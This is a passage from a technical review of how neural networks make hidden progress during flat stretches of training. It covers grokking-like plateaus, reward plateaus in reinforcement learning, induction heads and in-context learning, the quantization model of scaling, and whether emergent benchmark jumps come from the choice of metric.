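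Grokking depends on a fixed training set that the network can memorise. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu studied plateaus that occur even when every training step uses fresh examples. In this setting, training and test loss are nearly identical, and both stay flat before dropping.

In one study's main task, a transformer with one layer and one attention head was given a list of 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For a list that begins 3, 5, 16, the output should begin 3, 8, 4. The transformer quickly learned to copy the first number but stayed poor at the sums. Networks trained on other tasks also learned partial solutions during the plateau. On multi-digit addition, for example, the network learned the leading digit, which is the final carry of 0 or 1, before the others. Plotting accuracy separately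 for each position would have shown this progress, though it concerned the easiest part of the task.

The outputs were also highly repetitive. Within about 50 steps, the share of output tokens that matched the next one rose to about 0.8. The network's hidden states, the activations from which it predicts each token, became nearly parallel, with their average cosine similarity reaching about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). The untrained network showed neither pattern.

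Meanwhile, attention was improving. Solving the task requires each output to draw on one or two particular inputs, so Gopalani and Hu could measure the share of attention that went to the right places:

$$\text{attention progress}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs. Over all of training, this share rose from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely fell, and repetition and the similarity of hidden states declined.

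To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu altered it during training. Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and the similarity of its hidden states peaked at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau and increased repetition. They then gave a new network the final attention weights from a completed run and trained only the later layers from scratch. This network learned much faster, with no noticeable plateau. Starting with the final embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) or the final feed-forward layer did not have this benefit.

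These interventions give stronger causal evidence than timing alone, but they require knowing where attention should go, which nobody knows for most abilities of a large model. Repetition and hidden-state similarity are easier to measure because they do not require knowing the correct solution, but their form varies by task. When the network had to output running totals, for example, it used only a few distinct tokens rather than repeating adjacent ones. An alarm based on a decline in repetition or similarity would also need a known false-alarm rate.

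Gopalani and Hu also found the same two patterns in real language models. They took early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at four sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. Average hidden-state similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. So large models go through a similar phase, but it is over very early, and these measurements do not connect its end to any particular ability.

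### Reward plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each problem, a checker assigns each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. On coding and mathematics problems, the reward is often 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a common training method, compares the rewards of different attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is worse than the plateaus described so far, where the gradient still carried useful information.

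In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that models could not have seen solutions during earlier training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

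Training with the all-or-nothing reward produced no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases each program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with hardly any programs passing every test. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward, and for about 450 more steps fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. After that, the success rate suddenly climbed, and the trained model eventually solved close to 100 per cent of the problems. The plateau lasted well over a day, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end chips.

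A model can still learn when its success rate is below 1 per cent. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about half of all steps will include at least one success. The success rate looks flat on a linear scale, but a logarithmic plot might have shown movement.

The pattern recurred with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the same puzzles. Qwen also showed it on a second family of puzzles and on programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside moving shapes. The untrained model occasionally solved the bouncing-ball problems, so Sun and colleagues used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70 per cent. They call all of these jumps grokking. The mechanism differs from that of the original grokking, though, because the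 flat curve here plots the success rate on the training problems themselves, so the model had not memorised anything that it later replaced.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Sun and colleagues see their result as evidence of new abilities. It is good evidence that the starting model could not solve these puzzles in practice, but even if all 100 test problems had the same pass rate, 12,800 straight failures would be consistent with a rate of up to about one in 4,000.

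### Whether partial credit rose first

In the experiment that succeeded, partial credit rose before full success. One of Qwen's early answers shows what partial success could look like. Asked to find blue-red-red-red anywhere on a tape, the model designed a program that gave up at the first wrong colour. The program would correctly handle tapes that start with the pattern and tapes that lack it, but would miss the pattern if it appeared only later. After training, the model's program resumed scanning when a partial match failed.

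But partial credit also rose in a harder family of puzzles where full success never came. In these puzzles, the program has to put certain colours at the front of the tape, although the only painting operation adds them to the end. Sun and colleagues used the same reward, the fraction of tests passed. The score rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. An alarm based on rising partial credit would therefore have been false here, although it would have been correct for the first family.

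In both experiments, partial credit was also the reward the model was trained on, so some increase in it was expected, and it is difficult to treat as a passive measurement. Without that first stage, the model never learned the first family at all. Partial credit therefore helped cause the later success, which is different from predicting what would have happened anyway. A cleaner test would train a model on full success alone and record the fraction of tests passed without rewarding it.

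Progress on related tasks also did not reliably predict success on the target family. Sun and colleagues replaced the partial reward with practice on easier puzzles. Models that practised recognising patterns went on to master the target family, but those that practised comparing binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult.

### Mixing easy and hard problems

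Developers usually train on problems of many difficulties at once. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when this produces plateaus in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To solve a problem of length $L$ in their model, a transformer must apply $L$ operations in the right order, and it receives a reward only if the final result is correct. The transformer can already carry out a single operation, so training only has to adjust its attention to select the next one.

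If $\Delta$ measures how strongly the transformer favours the correct next step, the success rate and the learning signal for problems of length $L$ are approximately

$$\text{success}\approx\frac1d+\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)\Delta^L,\qquad \text{signal}\propto\Delta^L(1-\Delta),$$

where $d$ is the number of possible final results. The $1/d$ term is the chance of a lucky guess. The table ignores it and uses the same $\Delta$ for both lengths. (In the full model, longer problems have a lower $\Delta$ at any given moment.)

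| Margin per step, $\Delta$ | Success on 5 steps | Success on 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% |

The long problems contribute almost no signal at first because $\Delta^L is so small, so the early signal comes from the short problems. Training on them raises $\Delta$ until the long problems become learnable. By then, the short problems may be nearly solved, and the factor $1-\Delta$ makes their signal weak as well.

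How long this takes depends on $R$, the ratio between one problem length and the next. Huang and colleagues measure the plateau from the moment the model reaches 99 per cent success at one length to the moment it reaches 1 per cent at the next. When $R$ is large (formally, when it grows with the size of the problem), the plateau lasts on the order of

$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,C-1}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $L_{\max}$ is the longest problem, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $C$ is a constant that reflects how strongly the transformer's existing skill responds to its input. When $R$ is a fixed number of at least 2, the plateau is at most on the order of

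$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\,d^{\,\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)C-1}.$$

For example, if $C=10$, the exponent of $d$ is 9 in the first case and, with $R=2$, about 0.67 in the second. Once success at the new length becomes visible, mastery follows quickly in both cases.

The transformer improves during the long plateau, but neither reward curve shows it because success is already close to its maximum on short problems and close to zero on long ones. In principle, an observer could track the shrinking failure rate on short problems, but detecting very rare failures takes many samples.

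Huang and colleagues also trained real language models to multiply numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training mixture contained every length from three to nine digits, accuracy at each length rose sharply soon after accuracy at the previous length. With only three, six and nine digits, there was a long plateau, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero until training ended. A larger Qwen model behaved similarly with its own mixtures. These results are consistent with the theorem about when plateaus get longer, but where accuracy was still zero when training stopped, they do not show that it would have jumped later.

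In the theorem, problems differ only in length. In practice, hard problems may also require rarer skills or planning and search, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Training on easy problems might then do little to develop these abilities.

### From chosen tasks to large training runs

These experiments cannot show how common hidden progress is in large training runs, because the researchers chose tasks and settings that produce it. Small changes can make the effect disappear. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, one training recipe met all of the paper's criteria in at least 38 of 40 runs for networks with three to five hidden layers. No run met them all with a modulus of 23 instead of 31, or with a layer width of 512 instead of 256.

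Large runs also mix many kinds of problem. Sun and colleagues point out that easier problems dominate the average reward and obscure results on the problems a model has never solved. They recommend tracking the unsolved problems separately, which a developer can do without understanding the model's internals.

In the experiments with chosen rewards, Qwen3-4B made no progress on the colour-sequence puzzles when only full success counted, but it mastered them after about 100 steps of partial credit followed by a long plateau. A tester who had rewarded only full success, or had stopped 400 steps into the plateau, would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach the model this task.

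## Language models in training: in-context learning and other abilities

Ordinary language models learn many things at once from mixed text, and nobody picks that text to produce a plateau. The best-studied abrupt change in their training is the appearance of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the input to predict later text without changing the weights. Users rely on this ability when they give a chatbot three worked examples and ask for a fourth.

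### How an induction head works

Suppose, in an example from Barez and colleagues, that a model reads the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. C is a good guess because C followed B last time. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads. (Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which are separate attention operations that each select their own earlier tokens.)

A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position that holds C also records that B came just before. At the final B, an induction head in a later layer attends to a position whose record matches B. That position holds C, so the head raises the probability that C comes next. This works for any tokens, including random ones.

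An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to add information to each position about the token before it, so a one-layer transformer normally cannot implement the pair. The previous-token head is therefore a natural precursor to monitor, and a later section covers forecasts based on it.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning with a simple score,

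$$\text{score}=L_{500}-L_{50},$$

the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. The score is negative when the extra 450 tokens of context help.

In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and barely changed after that. A gap of 0.15 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 16 per cent more probability than the correct 50th, and a gap of 0.4 means about 49 per cent more. For the large models, the whole rise happened within the first 1 to 2 per cent of training.

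Induction heads formed during the same period of training. To find them, Olsson and colleagues fed each model a random sequence twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed it in the first. The one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The total loss curve showed this change as a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster. Olsson and colleagues note that the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Some of the change was also hidden in the average, because gains on some tokens were offset by losses on others. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley"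 both times before.

The flat score after the transition could also hide progress. Loss on the 50th token falls throughout training, so the model has to keep improving on the 500th token to maintain the same gap between the two losses, and it may need new mechanisms to do so.

Two changes that happen together need not be cause and effect. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for instance, that models might learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. To test the connection, they altered the architecture. Attention works by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the altered "smeared-key" models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

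$$\tilde k_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The blend supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

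Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, this eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational and comes from only 15 checkpoints per model. The study provides good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they give advance warning of it.

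### Gradual parts beneath a sharp change

An abrupt change can arise from parts that would each learn smoothly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained two labeled characters, followed by one of them again without its label, which the network had to supply. The labels were random for every input, so the network could only find the answer in the context.

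The network soon learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50 per cent accuracy and a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent. Induction heads appeared during the jump.

To find out which parts of the computation delayed learning, Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping. They held chosen parts at their ideal values throughout a new training run, so the network only had to learn the rest. The experiments pointed to three parts: the previous-token step, matching the current item to an earlier one, and copying the label to the output.

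| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Behaviour of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
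| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

The parts behave like factors in a product. If each of three factors has reached half its final value, the product has reached only an eighth of its final value. Each factor also gets little training signal while the other two are small, as in the idealised parity network.

These smooth curves come from altered runs, so they do not show that each part improves steadily in an ordinary run, but they show why tracking one part may not be enough. When Singh and colleagues supplied only the previous-token attention pattern, without the copying of information that goes with it, the plateau and drop looked much as before. Which part causes the delay also depends on the data. More kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels did the reverse.

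### Predicting the change from training settings

For induction heads, researchers can estimate the timing before a run starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters:

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch, and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With the Pythia settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), it gives about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore begin to form after fewer steps but more tokens.

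The correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation. Model size made no measurable difference. But the models they trained themselves had at most 350 million parameters, and the larger ones were all Pythia models with the same batch size and sequence length, so the formula has had little testing on large models with other settings.

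The effect of context length on induction heads also depends on the kind of task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow their emergence, the opposite of the effect in the formula. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer contexts have competing effects. In natural text, longer contexts give the model more tokens per step and more repeated phrases to learn from, but in a pure recall task they mainly make the right token harder to find.

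Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, no matter how often tokens reappeared.

During training, the attention score for induction heads gave little warning of the models' ability to complete repeated sequences, because accuracy at the task rose soon after the score did. In an example run, much of that delay came from the choice of metric, since accuracy does not change when the correct token climbs from last place among 50,257 to second. The correct token's average rank improved at about the same time as the attention score.

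The formula gives much earlier warning than watching the heads, but only because researchers had already seen the same change in many similar runs, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has observed.

### How a smooth loss can hide many abrupt gains

If abilities often arrive abruptly, the smoothness of most loss curves needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. Each one is either learned or not, and the model learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the share of tokens that need skill number $k$ follows a power law,

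$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the shares shrink and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes them add up to 1. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, the mean loss after $n$ skills is approximately

$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

For a numerical example, take $\alpha=1$ and suppose that each skill cuts the loss on its own tokens from 1 to 0.

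| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the latest skill | Mean loss | Fall in mean loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.058 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

A model learns each skill all at once, but learning the thousandth skill lowers the mean loss by only 0.1%. On logarithmic axes, the mean loss curve looks smooth and nearly straight.

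The model applies to evaluation curves over both scale and training time. A larger network has room for more skills. For training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful. In the example above, the hundredth skill would take 10,000 times as long to learn as the first.

They tested the idea on 500 sparse parity problems mixed together, some much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times and the overall loss fell smoothly. Networks of different sizes showed a similar pattern, with more noise.

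The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in finished Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, it fell sharply between one size and the next. For most, it improved at several sizes, which would fit the theory only if those tokens depended on several skills. A process that is gradual all the way down could explain the same curves more simply, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. (The next section covers variation between random seeds.)

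They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's weights would have to change to predict each one better. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with exponent −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08 from the loss curve. The method's uncertainty in the exponent is at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

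If the theory is right, someone could in principle forecast a skill by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. That would be difficult for a skill nobody has identified. It would also be difficult for a skill that depends on others, because the theory treats all skills as independent.

### Splitting the loss by direction

A token that depends on several skills may have a smooth loss curve even when plotted alone. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) for this problem and used it to find the hidden skill of carrying a one in addition.

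POLCA treats the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so that training traces a path through that space. At a series of checkpoints, it finds the directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly, and keeps those along which the average loss fell over the whole run. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, it then estimates how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along that direction:

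$$\Delta L_b(x)\approx\big(\text{slope of }x\text{'s loss along }b\big)\times\big(\text{distance moved along }b\big),$$

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is 3 and the weights move by −0.1, that direction lowers the loss on the example by 0.3. Movement along another direction might raise it by 0.3 at the same time, and the example's ordinary loss curve would stay flat.

POLCA adds up these changes over training to give each example a separate curve for every direction. It then groups examples with similarly shaped curves, one direction at a time, so the same token can belong to different groups for different skills.

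The results depend on the choice of directions. When Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by individual weights instead, the share of carries in the best group fell from 97 to 79 per cent, and the share of groups with a breakthrough during the plateau fell from about a third to 2 per cent.

POLCA was also applied to a 40-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename the noun before them changed in the opposite way to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves for these groups were smooth.

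The method dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, but sets no minimum size for the bend, so some of the late breakthroughs it counts may be slight. The rule alone does not produce them, though, since grouping by ordinary loss found no late breakthroughs under the same rule. The descriptions of the Wikipedia groups also depend partly on judgement, because Kangaslahti and colleagues refined automatic labels by hand. POLCA analyses a run after it ends, and the researchers did not test whether any of its curves could predict a later ability.

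### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

In two other studies, researchers identified an internal structure that formed before performance improved, then intervened during training to test its role. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often a head attended most strongly to the word that a grammatical analysis would connect to the current one.

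The researchers tested grammatical ability by giving the model pairs of sentences that differed in a small detail, only one of them grammatical, and checking which it rated as more probable. Syntactic attention rose sharply, and the grammar score began to rise soon afterwards. Both changes occurred during a steep fall in the training loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the rise in syntactic attention preceded the rise in the grammar score by at most around 10,000 steps. Someone watching only the loss would have known that something was changing, but not what.

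Chen and colleagues then trained models with an extra term in the loss that penalised attention between grammatically connected words:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum(\text{attention between connected words}).$$

A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 67 per cent on the grammar test, against 74 per cent for ordinary models, and showed no clear jump. This is good evidence that syntactic attention contributes to the ability. But guessing would score 50 per cent, so the suppressed models still learned a fair amount of grammar by other means. The penalty may also have harmed the models in other ways, because it discouraged them from using connected words for any purpose.

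A higher level of syntactic attention did not mean a better model. Models trained to have extra syntactic attention also scored 74 per cent, and they were worse at predicting missing words. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved word prediction at 100,000 steps, though this benefit faded with longer training.

### Recall circuits before factual knowledge

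In the other study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found structure forming while the loss was flat. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on each person using sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

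The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. The model began to link names to attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when it was about to state an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this attention is part of a recall circuit, which connects a name to the facts stored about it. Until the circuit exists, errors in predicting an attribute do not lead to useful corrections at the name, and the model learns the facts slowly.

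They tested this by training new models from scratch with attention patterns copied from different checkpoints of an earlier run. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because early training shifts attention from the name to the type of attribute. Anyone tracking the attention would therefore have seen it get worse before it improved.

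The recall circuit formed gradually over the plateau, so the lead time could be as long as the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold, so their result does not give a lead time in steps. Loss and accuracy were both flat during the plateau, so a continuous proxy based on the probability of the right answer would not have revealed the progress, much as in sparse parity.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often than others, apparently because the model could build the circuit on the people it saw most often and then use it for the rest. A lead time measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

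### What finished runs cannot establish

These studies needed interventions because a structure that appears before an ability may be a side effect of training rather than a cause of the ability. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability across random seeds, even though suppressing syntactic attention during training reduced ability.

Removing a structure from a finished model is not a sufficient test either, because an important structure can look irrelevant if other parts do the same job. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head from their trained network, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to about 98 per cent. Accuracy was about the same when they kept only that head and removed the others in its layer. Such redundancy also occurs outside their artificial task, since *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025)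 describes a small language model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads.

Removing a structure can also make it look essential when it is not. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may develop a structure early, stop needing it, and still fail without it because other parts have adapted to its presence. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that removing a circuit from a finished model does not show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear.

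Changing the training run is a stronger test, but the altered run may take a different course. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, at about step 6,000 the model developed another strategy for predicting words. Their result shows what happens without syntactic attention, which is slightly different from showing how an ordinary run depends on it.

None of these studies measured how often an early structure would be a false alarm on new runs. Many public models also lack the checkpoints needed to watch a structure form. Aoyama and colleagues found only one family of public models, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form. The first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

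## Benchmark scores re-analysed: real jumps or effects of the metric

The experiments so far followed individual networks through training. The debate over emergence in large language models started with benchmark scores of finished models that differed in scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not. By this definition, extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results.

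One example was a set of short arithmetic problems. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about $2\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, for the model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about $10^{23}$ operations, for the model with 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

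GPT-3's developers apparently misread one of these plateaus. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault. PaLM, a much larger Google model with the same basic design, later scored above chance.

Wei and colleagues also found signs of progress that benchmark scores did not show. They measured the loss on the correct answer for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss fell with scale even among small models whose benchmark scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that the scoring method explained all the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and cannot be partly right.

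### How exact-match scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can produce these jumps even when the models improve smoothly. In their illustration, the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, so the probability of getting a token right is

$$p(N)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad \alpha<0,$$

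which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens and the benchmark gives credit only if all of them are right. Then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{\,n},\qquad \text{average number of wrong tokens}\approx n(1-p).$$

For an answer of 20 tokens, the two scores compare as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
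| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

If a correct answer is 20 tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the average number of mistakes from ten to four, but exact-match accuracy is still only about 1 per cent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two mistakes on average and increases exact-match accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

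A small test makes the jump look sharper. When per-token accuracy is 0.70, exact-match accuracy is about 0.08 per cent, so a test with 500 questions would probably record no successes. If developers have also trained only a few large models, the plotted curve seems to jump from zero.

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is false for real models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If errors tend to occur in the same answers, exact-match accuracy is higher than in the table and rises less steeply.

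Multiple-choice scoring has a different kind of threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A common continuous alternative is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_j (q_j-y_j)^2,$$

where $q_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

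### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers were scored by exact match, performance on problems with longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

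They also generated more test questions. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length at roughly the rate the formula predicts. This is strong evidence that the jump on these two tasks came from the measurement, because it disappeared while the models and their outputs stayed the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they turned to published BIG-Bench scores. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in another researcher's hand-compiled list. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use those two metrics, though BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways. They were able to rescore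 LaMDA's outputs, and its jumps under multiple-choice scoring disappeared under the Brier score.

Chance could also explain some of the apparent jumps. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few of those will look abrupt by luck.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single characters but seemed to jump when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not whether that happened in any particular case in the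 literature. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Sometimes the pass-or-fail score is the one that matters in practice. If a 20-token command works only when every token is right, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 is nearly useless for writing it, and a model at 0.99 is very useful. The continuous score explains this jump, but what people can do with the model still changes abruptly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how forecasters use such scores to anticipate the jump.

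### A threshold that continuous scores do not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps that changing the metric did not remove. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They then plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size, so plotting against loss combines training time and scale on one axis.

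Scores improved from the start on 8 of 12 benchmarks. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. All three models stayed at chance level on these four until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Another 28 training runs of smaller models, with at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on all four.

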